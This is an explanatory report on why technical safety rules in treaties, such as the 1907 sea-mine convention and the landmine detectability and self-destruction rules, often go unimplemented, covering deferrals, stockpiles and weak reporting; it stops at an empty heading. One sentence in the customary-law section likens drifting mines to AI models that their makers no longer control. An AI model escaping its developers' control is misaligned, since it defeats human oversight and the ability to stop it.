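# Why technical safety requirements written into treaties go unimplemented in practice

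## What it takes for a safety requirement in a treaty to work

Some treaties contain technical safety requirements, which legally oblige governments to build a named protective feature, or a stated level of reliability, into a device. For example, a landmine must give off a strong enough signal for a metal detector to find it, an oil tanker must carry equipment that limits the oil it discharges, and a satellite must have a transmitter that operators can switch off from the ground. Governments and industry carried out some of these requirements, but others were in force for years with little effect on the hardware.

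An early example is the convention on contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, that governments agreed at The Hague in 1907. The text, published by the U.S. State Department, forbids a state to lay a drifting mine unless it becomes harmless within an hour of leaving its layer's control. The convention entered into force on 26 January 1910, according to the Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, but no navy had to alter a mine by that date. States without suitable mines had promised only to convert their stock "as soon as possible", and the rules applied in a war only if every country fighting had joined the convention.

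### The weapons treaties

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is one of three later weapons treaties that come up repeatedly in the history of such requirements. It restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, describes it as a framework, with general provisions in the convention itself and rules on particular weapons in five protocols, so states can add a protocol when a new weapon appears. The mines protocol regulates landmines without banning them. States tightened it in 1996, and the amended version contains most of the engineering rules on landmines.

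The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, or Ottawa Convention, came about because CCW members could not agree on a total ban on anti-personnel mines, as UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II* explains. The treaty forbids its members to use, stockpile, produce or transfer these mines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes near.

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small bombs. The *Guide to Cluster Munitions* (GICHD, 2009), from a demining centre in Geneva, lists other duties under the convention, including destroying stocks, clearing land and helping victims. The convention's definition, in Article 2, excludes a weapon with explosive bomblets only if it has every feature on a list. For example, it must contain fewer than ten bomblets, and each must weigh more than four kilograms and have an electronic self-destruction mechanism.

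Of the three treaties, only the CCW protocol lets a government keep its mines but requires it to make them safer. The Mine Ban Treaty bans anti-personnel mines regardless of their safety features, and the cluster munitions convention makes safety features a condition for exempting some weapons from its ban.

### How a treaty binds a state

States are bound by treaties they consent to, usually in two steps that the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* sets out. With most large treaties, a government first signs, which shows that the state means to continue and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The treaty becomes binding on the state when it ratifies. The time between signing and ratifying lets the government win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. A state that never signed can join later by accession, which has the same effect as ratification.

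Some states sign a treaty but never ratify it, as Italy did with the 1907 convention. Membership counts can blur the difference. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) puts the membership of the Convention on Cluster Munitions at 124 countries, which probably includes some that have signed but not ratified.

A treaty also needs to enter into force, which usually happens once a fixed number of states have consented. The amended mines protocol took two years and seven months, from May 1996 to December 1998. States that join later are bound later. Russia ratified the protocol in March 2005 and became bound by it that September. Joining the CCW also does not bind a state to all its protocols. In July 2023, by UNODA's count, 126 states belonged to the convention and 106 to the amended mines protocol.

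States can adjust what they accept. A reservation excludes or changes the legal effect of a provision for the state that makes it. Siam, now Thailand, ratified the 1907 convention without accepting the paragraph on drifting mines. A declaration only explains how a state interprets the text. South Korea made both when it ratified the amended mines protocol in 2001, according to Verdragenbank's *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996*. It reserved the right to use a small number of prohibited mines for training and testing. It also declared that the "cessation of active hostilities", when the duty to clear mines begins, means the day when a peace regime replaces the Korean armistice. Although formally an interpretation, this postpones the duty indefinitely. Some treaties prohibit reservations, as Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) notes of the Mine Ban Treaty.

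Finally, states can leave a treaty. Under the 1907 convention, a withdrawal took effect six months after notice and released only the state that gave it. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have recently left the Mine Ban Treaty, which Russia never joined. Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February 2026. Ukraine told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not permit. According to the Associated Press report of this news, *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (ABC News, 2026), 162 countries are still bound by the treaty.

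### What the mechanisms do

A landmine dropped from an aircraft can lie armed in a field. The amended mines protocol defines three ways it can stop being dangerous without injuring or killing anyone.

- **Self-destruction**: a built-in mechanism blows the mine up after a set time, and only fragments remain.
- **Self-neutralization**: a built-in mechanism makes the mine inoperable without destroying it. The casing and the explosive stay in the field.
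- **Self-deactivation**: an essential part, usually the battery, runs out for good, and the mine can no longer work. It too stays where it fell.

A farmer who finds a neutralized or deactivated mine cannot tell by looking that it no longer works, so someone still has to clear the field or people have to keep out of it.

Unlike a mine, a bomblet (which the treaties call a submunition) is meant to explode when it hits the ground. A shell, rocket or bomb opens in the air and releases large numbers of them. Some land in mud or catch in a tree and fail to explode. A munition that fails to explode and remains on the ground is a dud. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its factsheet *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)*, uses the formal term "unexploded ordnance" for munitions that failed to explode as intended. The draft protocol on cluster munitions that the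 United Nations (2011) published for CCW negotiators repeats the three definitions above almost word for word. In practice, though, self-destruction destroys a mine that has functioned as intended, while in a bomblet it is a backup that should fire after the impact fuze has failed.

The failure rate is duds as a share of all munitions of that type fired or laid. If 50 of 1,000 bomblets are duds, the failure rate is 5%. Duds are hard to count on a real battlefield, as investigators found with the Israeli M85 bomblet.

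### Annexes, equipment rules and performance rules

Treaties often put such figures in an annex. Article 3 of *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) obliges states to comply strictly with the protocol's Technical Annex, which makes the annex as binding as the articles. The division is practical because Article 4 can ban the use of undetectable anti-personnel mines in one sentence that any commander can follow, while the annex gives engineers a number. The annex also lets a state postpone particular sub-paragraphs and accept the rest of the protocol at once. China used this option when it ratified in 1998. Hungary declined it the same year and undertook to apply the annex even before the protocol entered into force.

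To meet the detectability requirement, an anti-personnel mine must contain, or have attached to it, something that gives a detector the same signal as 8 grams of iron in one lump. This is an equipment rule, meaning a requirement that a named device or feature be present, which an inspector can see. It is not a pure example, since the annex specifies the signal and leaves the choice of material open. But one inspector with an ordinary detector could check a mine in minutes.

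A performance rule requires a device to achieve a stated result. The annex sets one for mines scattered from a distance by aircraft, artillery or rockets. No more than 10% of the activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and each mine must have a backup self-deactivation feature so that no more than one in a thousand still functions after 120 days. If 100 mines in a field of 1,000 fail to self-destruct, the backup may therefore miss at most one of them.

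Testers measure a mine design's failure rate by laying a sample and waiting, and a stricter limit requires a larger sample. A design that fails 10% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 29 trials without a failure (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047), so 29 mines without a failure are fairly good evidence that a design meets the 30-day limit. Similar evidence for the one-in-a-thousand limit would require about 3,000 mines, a four-month wait and no failures. The result holds only for the test conditions, and mines stored for years and then scattered on frozen ground may do worse.

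The annex's wording also creates a legal difficulty because it requires manufacturers to *design and construct* mines to meet the limits. If a batch fails more often in the field than the limits allow, its owner can argue that the design complied and that bad luck or weather caused the extra failures.

### Five stages at which a requirement can stop

Between the text of a treaty and a safer device, a requirement has to get through five stages.

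1. **The treaty binds the state.** A requirement has no legal hold on a government that has not ratified, has made a reservation to the rule, or has withdrawn.
2. **The deadline has arrived.** Treaties often allow a deferral period, time in which a state may put off a requirement. The amended mines protocol permits up to nine years for older mines. The 1907 convention set no date at all for converting mines.
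3. **The manufacturer or the armed forces have fitted the feature.** This covers the devices a state would actually use, including old stock, and not only new models. The 8-gram rule, for instance, deals separately with mines made before and after 1 January 1997.
4. **The feature works in use.** It has to function after years of storage, in mud, cold or heavy vegetation, and in the hands of people who may be in a hurry.
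5. **Outsiders can check it.** Other governments, inspectors or independent researchers need some way of finding out whether the feature is there and whether it works.

The order matters because a requirement that stops at stage one or two may leave every device unchanged without anyone breaking the law, so it can go unimplemented without being violated. A state that uses mines without the feature after its deadline, however, has broken its promise. Whether a failure at stage four is a violation is less clear, for the reason just given about design.

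Stage five differs from the others because a feature can be present and reliable without any outsider knowing it. Without a check, outsiders have to take a government's word about stages three and four. Members of the amended mines protocol report each year on matters that can include their steps to meet the technical requirements, and they undertake to consult one another over problems, but the protocol gives nobody a right to inspect a depot or test a mine. In 2006, according to the ICRC, CCW members added a mechanism for calling meetings on compliance. Hungary went further in its own declaration and proposed to gather its remaining mines in one store, partly to make inspection by international monitors easier.

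The cases of mines, bomblets, ships, satellites and recorders do not all stop at the same stage, and some get through all five.

Most law on artificial intelligence (AI) is domestic or European Union law rather than treaty law. CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons in an expert group since 2017, and the group adopted eleven guiding principles in 2018 and 2019, but these are not a protocol. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that enforcement of one set of EU rules began in August 2026. An EU regulation applies to companies directly, without ratification or reservations. Comparing AI systems with weapons, ships or satellites is therefore useful mainly for understanding how engineering rules fare once they are law, rather than how states consent to treaties. The two AI rules that most closely resemble the older requirements are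 a duty to keep an event log, which is an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system did, and a duty to provide a stop function, which lets a person halt a running system and leave it in a safe state.

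## Sea mines that must become harmless: the 1907 Hague rules

After the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, China, which had stayed neutral, complained that unanchored contact mines had killed 500 to 600 of its people. *Anchored and Floating Mines* (1914), an article in New Zealand's Manawatu Herald, reports the complaint in its account of how governments drafted the 1907 Hague convention.

### How the mines work and what would disarm them

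A moored contact mine is a steel shell that holds explosive and enough air to float. A wire rope ties it to a heavy sinker on the seabed and keeps it a little below the surface, where a ship's hull can strike it. A blow to one of the horns sticking out of the shell fires the detonator.

Wadlow (1948), in *Mechanical Engineering Aspects of Naval Mining*, explains how a ship laid mines at the right depth. The crew pushed the mine and sinker off the stern together. A weight hung below the sinker on a measured length of wire. When the weight touched the bottom, the drum that unwound the mooring rope locked, and the sinker dragged the mine under as it sank the remaining distance. A three-metre wire left the mine about three metres below the surface.

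Moorings wear out because waves rock mines that float near the surface, repeatedly straining their ropes. Wadlow, a scientist in the British navy's research service, reports that a mine could last two years in fairly sheltered water but only months, or even weeks, in the North Atlantic. Some mines in any large minefield will therefore break loose.

An electrical switch held closed by the pull on the mooring rope can disarm a mine that breaks loose. In the British mines that Wadlow describes, the switch closed only under the full pull of the floating mine. If the rope broke, a spring opened the switch and the horns could no longer fire the detonator. The spring had to be strong because a long piece of rope might still hang from the mine and pull on the switch. The switch also kept the mine unarmed until the sinker had pulled it under, so Wadlow discusses it among the precautions that protect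 the minelaying ship. Navies therefore had their own reason to fit one, whatever the treaty required.

A drifting mine floats free from the start. It has no mooring whose loss could trip a switch, so it needs a timer. Wadlow describes several that British and German mines used for other purposes:

- plugs of compressed chemical that dissolve in anything from a few minutes to a few hours, which delayed arming;
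- clockwork that disconnects the detonator or short-circuits the battery after a set time;
- a thin steel disk that corrodes in seawater at a chosen rate until the mine floods and sinks.

A soluble plug or a clock could meet a one-hour limit. British designers also built in a margin. One of their timers, set for a number of weeks, could run up to 30% short but was not supposed to run over, so an error would disarm the mine early.

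Such devices can still fail. Some mines had a second switch that water pressure held on. If the mine came to the surface, perhaps after a year or two under water, a spring had to push the switch back to "off". Sand or marine growth could jam the switch, and designers packed anti-fouling paste inside to slow the growth. Engineers tested the laying gear in a tank 60 feet deep, but they could rarely examine a mine that had failed at sea.

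### The three rules

Article 1 of *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) forbids the use of:

- drifting contact mines, unless they become harmless at most an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them;
- moored contact mines that stay dangerous after breaking loose from their moorings;
- torpedoes that stay dangerous after missing their target.

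These are performance rules, so each navy could choose its own mechanism. The rule for moored mines that stay in place is much weaker. Under Article 3, states need only "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time.

According to the Manawatu Herald, Britain had proposed going further, with a total ban on unanchored contact mines and on moored ones that stay live when they break away. States with small navies wanted to keep drifting mines but accepted that the mines should go dead after a short time. The Italian delegate pointed out that mines were a cheap defence for weak navies. Germany objected to the one-hour limit. A German admiral argued that a fleeing squadron might need to drop mines to slow its pursuers, and that mines that went dead within an hour would be of little use for that. Germany offered instead to give up drifting mines entirely for five years, but too few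 delegations supported the idea.

### Clauses that weakened the rules

In Article 6, states promised to convert older mines "as soon as possible". Britain tried to add a time limit and failed, so a navy could keep its old mines for years and say that conversion was under way. Later mine treaties replaced this open-ended promise with fixed deferral periods. In a declaration that Verdragenbank reproduces, the Ottoman delegation refused even the open-ended duty to convert, and declined to promise improvements that were "not yet universally known". Its objection to promising unknown improvements was reasonable, because navies kept their designs secret and the convention gave nobody a right to see a working mechanism.

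Article 7 weakened the convention more, because it made the rules apply only if every country in a war had joined. The Dutch register does not list Russia, and it shows that the Ottoman Empire, Italy, Bulgaria and Greece signed in 1907 but never ratified. Russia was at war from the first days of August 1914, so the convention did not legally bind anyone in the First World War, although Britain, France, Germany and Austria-Hungary had all ratified it. The same thing happened in September 1939, because Poland had never joined.

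The reservations mattered less than one would expect from their number. France and Germany both rejected Article 2, which bans laying mines off an enemy's coast solely to stop merchant ships, but neither made a reservation to Article 1. Germany considered Article 2 ineffective because the state laying the mines could always claim some other purpose. Siam and the Dominican Republic both refused the one-hour rule for drifting mines, but the Dominican Republic never ratified the convention.

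The convention was to run for seven years from January 1910, and its members promised to reopen the question of mines six months before it expired. That date fell in July 1916, during the First World War. Under Article 11 the convention continued for every member that did not withdraw, and governments have never replaced it.

### Mines adrift in the two World Wars

*Naval Mines, Decorative and Deadly*, an article from the Flanders Marine Institute (VLIZ), describes mines washing up on Belgian beaches during the First World War. According to the article, the warring navies laid 235,000 mines. One British model, the Mark III, worked so badly that hundreds ended up on beaches around the North Sea.

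The best count comes from the neutral Netherlands. According to the Dominion's *Peril From Drifting Mines* (1917), the Dutch had recorded 487 mines ashore by 1 March 1915 and 918 a year later. Of the 918, 484 were British, 175 German, 58 French and 201 of unknown origin. More than 500 others drifted onto the coast of Jutland in Denmark over two years, and Sweden warned ships that a whole minefield had broken loose in the Baltic.

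These figures show that moorings often failed, but not whether the mines were live. The Dutch government avoided saying which mines were still dangerous, since that would have accused one side or the other. The Dominion took much of its article from a British magazine writer, H. C. Ferraby, who claimed that diplomats knew very few of the German mines to be dead. He also counted the 201 unknown mines as German because, he said, all British and French mines carried marks of origin. He was writing for a British public in wartime and named no source, so his claims are weak evidence about German mines. The article also leaves out how many of the 484 British mines were live.

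The men who dealt with the mines often could not tell either. *De Eerste Wereldoorlog door Nederlandse ogen* (Kammelar, Sicking and Wielinga, 2007) reprints the memoir of J. J. L. van Zuylen, a Dutch officer who volunteered in 1917 to dismantle mines on the islands of South Holland after a short, very simple training. He wrote that new models kept arriving and that nobody could tell from the outside what was inside or how it worked. In the summer of 1918 he took apart an unfamiliar mine on a beach that police had just cleared of holidaymakers, using a hammer and pincers from his house. He put his success down to luck.

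A live mine on a beach either was built without a disarming device or had one that failed. The difference matters under the 1907 rules because Article 6 excused a navy that had not yet converted its stock, while a failed device meant that the navy had tried to comply. None of the wartime counts separates the two kinds of mine.

A dead mine is just as hard to interpret, because a disarming switch may have worked or the firing gear may have rotted. According to Hansard (1938), the Admiralty told Parliament in March 1938 that 14 explosive-filled mines had washed ashore or come up in fishing nets around Britain in the three years to June 1936. None could have exploded through its own mechanism, and disposal teams had to fit new primers to destroy them. If these mines dated from the First World War, as seems likely, they had spent almost twenty years in the sea.

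On 21 November 1939 Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, told the House of Commons that German mines had sunk more than ten ships in three days, six of them neutral. Hansard (1939) records his complaint that Germany had announced as recently as 17 September that it would observe the convention. He accused Germany of ignoring provisions that included the one-hour rule for drifting mines. Germany's announcement mattered because the convention had already ceased to apply under Article 7.

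The next day Captain Plugge, a member of Parliament, asked what evidence the government had that German mines stayed live when they broke adrift. The minister only referred him to the prime minister's statement, which dealt mostly with the legal position (Hansard, 1939). A day later the Admiralty reported that 15 mines, all German, had come ashore in Britain in a fortnight, again without saying how many were live (Hansard, 1939). The government may have had evidence from mines its experts had taken apart and kept it secret, as navies usually did.

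At least one mine was live after the war. Hansard (1946) records a question about a mine that struck a rock on the north-east coast of England and exploded, damaging about 200 houses. If it was a British moored mine of the type Wadlow describes, its switch failed, but if it was German, the explosion alone doesn't show whether it had one.

### Mines triggered by magnetism or sound

The convention covers "automatic contact mines", but by 1939 Britain and Germany had both developed mines that fire when a ship's steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field. Later types respond to a ship's noise or to the drop in water pressure beneath a moving hull. Lawyers call all of these influence mines. Many are ground mines, heavy cylinders that lie on the seabed in shallow water. A ground mine has no mooring to break, so the rule about breaking loose would not make it harmless even if the convention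 applied to it. It can stay dangerous long after a war.

Other influence mines float on a mooring rope and can break away like any contact mine. On a strict reading, the convention does not cover these either, as Letts (2014) accepts in *Beyond Hague VIII*. Magnetic mines, which the convention's construction requirements did not cover, may have sunk some of the ships that Chamberlain spoke of.

### Whether the rules bind everyone as custom

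Customary law can also bind states without a treaty. A rule becomes customary when states generally follow it because they regard it as law. Only about thirty states ever joined the convention, and Article 7 limits it further, so its practical force today depends largely on custom.

Plotnikov (2025), in *International Law on Naval Mines*, gives the fullest case against treating the convention as customary law. The convention's members chose to apply it only among themselves. Russia, Spain and Portugal, all naval powers, never joined. The International Court of Justice has dealt with the convention at least twice without calling it customary. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, about mines in Albanian waters, the court based Albania's duty to warn shipping on general principles and said it was not relying on the convention.

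Even so, Plotnikov concludes that the rules rest on principles that bind every state, such as the duty to distinguish warships from civilian ships. He cites military manuals as support. The San Remo Manual, published by a group of legal experts in 1994, largely restates the 1907 rules but omits the words "automatic" and "contact", so its rules cover every kind of mine. The British manual of 2004 follows it, the American one uses similar wording, and Plotnikov found no state that denies that the rules apply to influence mines. He also suggests applying some of them to sea drones that lie in wait and use AI to identify enemy warships. AI models whose makers no longer control them pose a similar problem.

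Letts goes further, writing that in several cases the international court has reinforced or affirmed principles that derive from the convention and from custom. One is that a state at war must keep some control over its mines or be able to make them safe if it loses control. This seems too strong for the disarming rule, because in both judgments that Plotnikov discusses, the court was concerned with warning ships about mines, which a government can do without changing the mines.

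There is a good argument that the convention shaped customary law, although navies had little legal reason to comply with it during the wars that followed. States kept copying its rules into their manuals, and governments accused of laying drifting mines tend to deny it rather than defend the practice. But the manuals are evidence of what states accept as law, and poor evidence of how their mines are built. They do not refute Levie's judgment, in *Mine Warfare and International Law* (1972), that the mining campaigns of both World Wars had amply shown how inadequate the 1907 controls were.

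### The Black Sea since 2022

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies and partners have reportedly found more than 100 mines floating in the Black Sea (Pedrozo 2024, *Use of Naval Mines During an International Armed Conflict*). In March 2022 Russia's security service said that hundreds of Ukrainian mines had broken from their cables near Ukrainian ports. Ukraine's foreign ministry accused Russia of setting mines adrift to discredit Ukraine. Recovering a Ukrainian mine may not show who released it, because Russia seized Ukrainian mines when it occupied Crimea in 2014.

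The Dutch register lists neither Russia nor Ukraine as a party to the 1907 convention on sea mines. Their position is slightly unclear because the Soviet Union told the Netherlands in 1955 that it recognised the Hague conventions, and the list it attached included this one. Ukraine confirmed that statement for itself in 2015 but did not repeat the list. Ukraine's military handbooks include the convention among the treaties relevant to its forces, but the head of the Ukrainian navy's legal branch considers that Ukraine is not a party and follows the rules anyway. Plotnikov agrees that neither country has joined.

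Some of the floating mines were probably live. The Estonian cargo ship Helt sank near Odesa on 3 March 2022, allegedly after hitting a drifting Russian mine, and in September a mine that had allegedly broken free damaged a Romanian minesweeper near the Romanian coast. If those accounts are right, at least two mines either had no disarming device or had one that did not work. Plotnikov writes that it is not known what types of mine Ukraine used, whether they become harmless when they break loose, or whether that function was original or added during installation. He expects that an investigation will have to wait until the war ends.

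### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Iran laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz during its war with the United States. In June the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, estimated that about 80 lay in the usual shipping lanes (Bloomberg, *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz's Shipping Lanes*, 2026). An interim peace deal made Iran responsible for removing them, but it was unclear how much it had done. US forces announced in August that they had cleared the lanes. The operation took four and a half months, according to *The US Navy Says the Hormuz Mine Routes Are Now Clear* (Kazianis, 2026). On 29 November US forces destroyed an Iranian sea drone that was being used to try to lay more mines (Schuler, *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

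Iran signed the 1907 convention, as Persia, but never ratified it, so under Article 7 the treaty does not apply here either, although the United States is a party. Much of Iran's stock falls outside the text in any case. Sutton (2026), in *Guide To Iran's Naval Mines*, describes one traditional moored mine with contact horns, the Maham-1, the kind of weapon the delegates had in mind in 1907. The Maham-3 is also moored but detects ships by sound. The Maham-2 and Maham-6 lie on the seabed. Fletcher (2026), in *US blows up Iranian drone in struggle against magnetic mines*, identifies the mines in the current fighting as magnetic.

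Nobody appears to have established publicly whether any of these mines disarm themselves. Sutton gives their weights, depths and triggers, and says that some can wait several days before arming or ignore a set number of ships before firing, but does not mention a mechanism for disarming a mine that breaks loose. The American statements that Schuler quotes concern where the mines are and whether the lanes are open. Iran's claims are of little help. Its Revolutionary Guards have repeatedly announced that ships have struck mines, but naval experts doubt this, according to *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026). Iran gains from shipowners' fear of the mines, so it has little reason to publish evidence that a stray one would be harmless.

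## Landmines that metal detectors can find

Checking whether a landmine contains enough metal for a detector to find is much easier than checking whether a moored sea mine will become harmless when its rope breaks, which nobody can tell by looking. The metal also keeps the landmine detectable for as long as it lies in the ground.

### How a detector finds a mine

A metal detector sends a changing current through a coil of wire in its search head, creating a changing magnetic field that passes into the soil. In a piece of metal, the field sets up small circulating currents, called eddy currents. These create their own weak magnetic field, which the detector turns into a sound. Plastic, wood and explosive barely conduct electricity, so they give no signal.

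A metal detector's signal fades quickly with depth, because the field weakens on its way down and the metal's response weakens on its way back. For a small object further away than the width of the coil, both weaken roughly with the cube of the distance, so doubling the depth can cut the signal to a sixty-fourth (1/2³ × 1/2³). Deminers can turn up the sensitivity, but then the detector also responds to nails and shell splinters, and they have to dig each one up as if it were a mine.

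Armies took advantage of this by making mines with plastic cases and only a tiny metal part, such as a firing pin, so that enemy engineers would struggle to find them. Plastic is also light and cheap, and it doesn't rust. The American M14, a typical example, is 56 mm across and 40 mm high and holds 29 grams of explosive, enough to maim the person who steps on it. According to the reference page *M14*, it is very hard to detect. It has turned up in 17 countries, and manufacturers in Vietnam, Turkey, Myanmar and India have made copies or variants.

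### The eight-gram rule

Under *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996*, an anti-personnel mine must produce a detector signal at least as strong as that of 8 grams of iron "in a single coherent mass". The single mass matters because eddy currents need unbroken metal to flow through, so the same weight of filings mixed into the plastic would usually give a weaker signal. The protocol also bans mines that a detector's magnetic field sets off, which would have been an obvious way round the rule.

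Manufacturers must build the metal into any mine they produce after 1 January 1997. For older mines, an army may instead attach the metal before laying them, as long as it is not easy to remove.

The rule sets no detection depth, and it relies on "commonly-available" detection equipment without naming any. When Russia joined, it declared that it takes this to mean equipment available in Russia. These gaps do less harm because the rule uses iron as its benchmark, so a tester can compare any detector's signal from the mine with its signal from 8 grams of iron.

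The rule also does not mention mines that were already in the ground. France, Israel and South Korea declared that they did not have to remove or replace theirs, and Verdragenbank's *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* records no objection from any other member.

Finally, the rule restricts the use of undetectable mines, not their storage. An army may attach the metal at any time before laying a mine, so it can keep a depot full of undetectable mines without breaking the rule.

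### Adding metal to an old mine

The United States modified the M14 by gluing a metal washer to the bottom, and its forces are not authorised to use unmodified mines, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *M14 / M16 Anti-Personnel (AP) Mines*. The washer has no moving parts, needs no power, and can be fitted without opening the mine or touching the fuze, so the main risk is that the glue fails.

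The metal costs very little. Pakistan may have held about six million anti-personnel mines, and adding 8 grams to each would take about 48 tonnes of iron. Unpacking the mines, gluing on the washers and repacking them would cost more, but the work is simple. Making old mines destroy themselves is much harder, because it means replacing the fuze or adding a timer.

Detectable mines have a military disadvantage because the enemy's engineers can find them. But detectability also helps the army that laid them, which has to clear its own minefields and whose soldiers sometimes have to cross them.

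### The nine-year deferral

A state that could not comply at once could declare, when it joined, that it would defer the rule for its older mines for up to nine years. It could also defer the protocol's limits on self-destruction and self-deactivation. Six states used one or both options.

| State | Joined | Deferred detectability | Deferred self-destruction and self-deactivation | Position in November 2007 |
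|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | November 1998 | Yes | Yes | Declared its deferral over |
| Pakistan | March 1999 | Yes | Yes | No declaration |
| Ukraine | December 1999 | No | Yes | No declaration |
| Latvia | August 2002 | Yes | No | Ended its deferral on 19 July 2007 |
| Belarus | March 2004 | No | Only for mines not scattered from a distance | Declared its deferral over |
| Russia | March 2005 | Yes | Yes | No declaration |

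Five of these declarations appear in Verdragenbank, but Latvia's does not. Human Rights Watch (2008) lists Latvia among the states that deferred the detectability requirement, and UN conference records confirm that it told other members when its deferral ended.

The nine years ran from the protocol's entry into force in December 1998, regardless of when a state joined, so no deferral could last beyond 3 December 2007. Pakistan could defer for almost the whole period, while Russia had only two years and three months after it became bound. A state that joined after 2007 could not defer at all.

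During the deferral, states only had to minimise their use of undetectable mines "to the extent feasible", but they could not export them. Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* (2013), from the research arm of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, reports that Pakistan laid very large numbers of mines along its border with India between December 2001 and mid-2002, its last confirmed use of anti-personnel mines. The detectability rule did not yet cover its older mines, so Pakistan could have legally laid undetectable ones. Pakistan says it has since cleared all the mines it laid in that period.

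### What happened to the old mines

The members of the protocol met on 6 November 2007, four weeks before the deadline. According to the United Nations' *Summary record of the 1st meeting* (2010), representatives of the ICRC and Human Rights Watch asked whether the deferral would end for every state. The chair asked the states that had used it to report their progress, and China and Belarus answered. Pakistan's delegate had already said that his country made only detectable mines, but this did not cover its older mines. The United Nations' *Final Document* (2007) asked the remaining states to formally withdraw their declarations and report what they had done.

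China told the meeting that its army had got rid of over 50 tons of outdated anti-personnel mines and was starting to adapt the usable ones. It assured members that its mines would meet the requirements before the deadline. A year later, the head of its delegation said that the army was still destroying mines that did not meet them (Cheng, 2008, *Statement by H.E. Mr. Cheng Jingye*). The two statements are consistent because China could legally keep such mines as long as it did not lay them. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs says that modifying old stock has brought the mines in service up to the standard.

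Nobody outside China can check this, and even the size of its stockpile is uncertain. In 2014 Chinese officials told Landmine Monitor that they had fewer than five million anti-personnel mines. The Monitor had earlier estimated 110 million, based on interviews with foreign officials in the 1990s. China said it had destroyed several hundred thousand over two decades, far too few to explain the difference. Either the old estimate was far too high or China destroyed many more mines than it has said. According to the China profile in Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*, the government reports destroying mines every year but doesn't give numbers or types.

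Pakistan wrote in 2002 that its development, production and use of mines already took account of all the technical requirements (Pakistan). In its *National annual report* (2005), Pakistan said that its old mines "are being made detectable", so the work was unfinished three years later. In 2007 it reported that it had met the deadline, but Landmine Monitor found no details of how or when it had done so.

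Pakistan reported destroying 43,248 anti-personnel mines between 2000 and 2009, and labelled 87% of them "ND", which probably stands for "non-detectable". In 2012, five years after the deadline, it destroyed another 645 mines with this label. Pakistan does not say where these came from, so they may have been mines that the army seized from armed groups. The total destroyed is less than 1% of the six million mines that the Monitor thinks Pakistan had. If that estimate is right, Pakistan must have modified most of its undetectable mines, or it still has them.

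The Russia profile in Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* reports that the defence minister put the country's stock at 46 million anti-personnel mines in 2000 and 26.5 million in 2004, and expected to destroy 23.5 million of those by 2015. Russia said that in 2010 alone it destroyed more than 464,000 mines that did not meet international requirements. It also says it stopped making blast mines, which injure with the explosion itself, in 1997. Most of the Russian types that observers found in Libya in 2019 and 2020 injure with fragments, usually of steel, which a detector finds easily. Russia may therefore have met much of the detectability requirement by changing the kind of mine it uses.

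### What the annual reports leave out

Members' annual reports need only cover "any of" six matters, including the technical requirements, so a government can choose what to cover. The standard set of seven forms has one for technical requirements, but it is little more than an empty box, with no questions about how many mines a state has, how many it has modified or how it tested them. Pakistan's 2005 entry has eight short paragraphs and no figures. According to the entry, officers from Pakistan's own engineer and ordnance corps carry out the inspections.

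Governments can also restrict who sees their reports. South Korea's 2025 report is not available to other members. If nothing has changed, a state can send a summary sheet instead of a full report, so a vague statement may go unrevised for years.

Many states don't report. In 2007, 46 of the 88 members reported. The United Nations' *Draft final document* (2025) lists reports from 66 of 107, including China, India and Russia but not Pakistan. Pakistan also sent nothing in 2021 or 2022, according to a later country profile in Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*.

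The reports have some use. The United Nations' *CCW Amended Protocol II Database* holds more than a thousand of them, and researchers can compare a government's statements from year to year, such as Pakistan's claims about its old mines.

### The failed rules on anti-vehicle mines

The eight-gram rule covers only anti-personnel mines. An anti-vehicle mine in a road can destroy a bus or an aid truck, and one with little metal is just as hard to find. CCW experts spent more than four years on possible rules for these mines. The United Nations' *Report of the Work in 2006 on Mines Other Than Anti-Personnel Mines* (2006) describes how far they had got a month before the decisive conference.

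The coordinator of the talks offered three options:

- a binding rule that an anti-vehicle mine must give the eight-gram signal when buried 5 cm deep, with up to 12 years' deferral;
- an optional annex that each state could accept or refuse;
- a list of voluntary good practices.

Even the first option was weaker than the existing anti-personnel rule in one respect, because it exempted mines inside a marked area that soldiers guarded or fenced.

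Many delegations wanted a binding rule. Others, whom the coordinator did not name, argued that it might weaken essential parts of their national defence for only a marginal gain, since in their view anti-vehicle mines did limited harm to civilians. Some delegations liked the optional annex as a compromise, while others disliked having rules that bound only some members. One delegation wanted to drop these proposals and instead ban states from using anti-vehicle mines outside their own territory.

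The CCW works by consensus, so a few states could block a protocol on anti-vehicle mines, and the conference in November 2006 ended without one. A year later the UN Mine Action Service complained that members had given the subject too little attention. It was still asking for all such mines to be detectable.

The price of the metal cannot have been the main obstacle, because a washer works just as well on a large mine. The opponents said they were concerned about defence. Armies lay anti-vehicle mines to stop or delay tanks, and engineers can clear a path faster if they can find the mines. The claim about limited harm is harder to judge, because the opponents were weighing civilian casualties against a military benefit that only they could assess.

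### How far states met the rule

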